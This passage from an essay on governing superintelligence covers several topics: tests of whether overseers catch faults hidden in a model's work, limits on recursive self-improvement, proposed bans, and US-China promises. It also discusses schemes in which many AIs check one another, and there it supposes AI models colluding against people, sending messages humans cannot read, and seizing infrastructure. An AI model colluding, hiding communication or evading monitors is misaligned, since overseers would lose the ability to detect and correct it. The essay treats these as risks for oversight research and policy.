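Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring comes closest to measuring the gap, because it depends on both the machine and the people. Researchers could hide 100 faults in each model's work and count how many the overseers find with their usual tools. If the overseers find 95 in one model's work and 60 in the next one's, the gap has widened in a way that weakens oversight. Training the overseers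 better would raise the number they find. The test is limited because a superintelligence might hide faults much better than the researchers can.

A single measure can be useful without being complete. Police test drivers' breath for alcohol because the test is quick and hard to dispute, even though it doesn't detect sleeping pills. The alcohol limit works partly because few drinkers would switch to sleeping pills to get around it. AI companies, however, already have another way to improve their models and would use it more as soon as a cap on perplexity began to cost them money.

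Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing all the laboratories' models.

### Bans, self-improvement and promises between states

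Other proposals would restrict different things, and most of them have no inspector yet.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | How far models exceed people | Auditors who can see training code and data, but OpenAI names none |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | AI research that AI does without human oversight | Outside evaluators working inside the companies |
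| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems that could lead to it | American officials, within the United States |
| 2025 public statement | All development of superintelligence, until scientists and the public accept it | Nobody named |
| American and Chinese statements | AI outside human control, particularly in military decisions | Nobody named |

Recursive self-improvement is an obvious target for limits because it could widen the gap between machines and people faster than people can respond. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. A machine that improved that quickly could pass several thresholds between tests. According to Mowshowitz, Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and wants international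 coordination to enforce formal safety standards.

Kaplan writes that people must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". What that requires depends on what counts as oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to measure how much of AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk staff have. They could see far more than people without that access, to whom a data centre doing AI research looks much like one doing any other work. But they would depend on the company's permission unless a law guaranteed their access.

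Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. To prevent superintelligence, legislators have to ban something that comes before it, because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed could come too late. But today's models already have many of the abilities a superintelligence would need, so a broad list of precursors could make existing products illegal.

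The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the public statement in October 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. These conditions are stricter than OpenAI's, because a company couldn't meet them just by demonstrating its own safeguards. The statement doesn't specify how to measure consensus or enforce the prohibition.

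Governments could enforce such a limit, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, have so far mainly talked. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

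Even a written promise would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

Vinge argued in 1993 that no ban would work, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He had a similar objection to building strict rules into the machines. The rules would make them less capable, so competitors would build more dangerous machines without the rules.

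Inspectors have one advantage: training a leading model takes a great many chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But counting chips is easier than judging what a company does with them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. Laws like this need regular revision, and officials may turn to AI for help with it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the laws that govern them.

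### Making people more capable

People could also narrow the gap by increasing their own intelligence. Vinge called this intelligence amplification and thought it was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so improving human minds should be easier than working out what they are and then building machines that match them. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted research on better teamwork between people and computers, and on direct links between computers and the brain.

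Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than AI, but he found some of his own suggestions "a little scary". Amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly. A creature designed from scratch might be gentler. LeCun hopes to build machines without the drive to dominate, but an enhanced person would already have it. Ordinary people would also face a capability gap with these enhanced humans.

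Elon Musk expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", as Mills reports, and backs technology that would amplify the brain with machine computation. His company Neuralink makes brain implants that let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. This is very valuable to them, but a healthy person may gain little from a faster connection. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, even when typing or playing a fast video game. Vinge imagined a link to the optic nerve that carried a million bits per second, 100,000 times as fast, but the person would still have to think about what arrived.

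The machine part of an enhanced person might also soon do most of the thinking. Suppose an implant does as much thinking as the brain at first, then doubles its capacity every year while the brain stays the same. After ten years, the brain does about 0.1% of the thinking. The person could still be in charge, just as a director can run a company while doing a tiny share of its work, but she would have to understand the implant's work well enough to direct it. If the implant works out the options and her brain only approves one, she has little more control than the official with ten seconds per case. She may even be worse off, because she could mistake the implant's suggestions for her own ideas.

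People can also become more capable without surgery, by using AI to help oversee AI. europe.pub quotes OpenAI on AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". On this view, the gap that matters is the one that remains when people use all the help they can get. But people can narrow that gap safely only if they can trust the machines that help them.

### Many machines that check one another

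Some people hope that many AIs could keep each other in check, so that people wouldn't have to match any of them. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* expresses a related belief, that the future will be safer if power is broadly distributed. In 1788, James Madison defended the separation of powers in the American constitution on similar grounds, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". If one machine tried to seize a power grid, machines with other owners would have reason to stop it or at least report it.

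The main objection is that the machines may side with each other against people. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, but their rivalry did not protect Poland, which they divided up between 1772 and 1795 while preserving the balance of power among themselves. Superintelligences might reach such a deal more easily than monarchs did, because copies of the same model can predict each other's choices and might exchange messages that no human could interpret.

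Suppose a plot needs ten AIs to keep quiet, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The plot stays secret only about 11% of the time if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that all decide alike, however many copies there are. Models from different companies should therefore watch each other better than copies of one model would. Vaid's experiments offer some support, since the models differed in how readily they copied a teammate's cheat. However, those agents were only copying and had little to gain.

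The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that people can make collusion difficult by using varied systems, giving each a limited task and restricting how they communicate. People could also send the machines fake invitations to join a plot and reward any machine that reports one. Because a real invitation could then be a trap, machines would be less likely to accept it, but only as long as they couldn't distinguish real invitations from fake ones.

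The balance also depends on the machines being roughly equal. If one improved itself much faster than the others, the others might be no more able than people to restrain it. So even a plan that relies on many AIs to check one another needs a limit on how far any one AI can get ahead.
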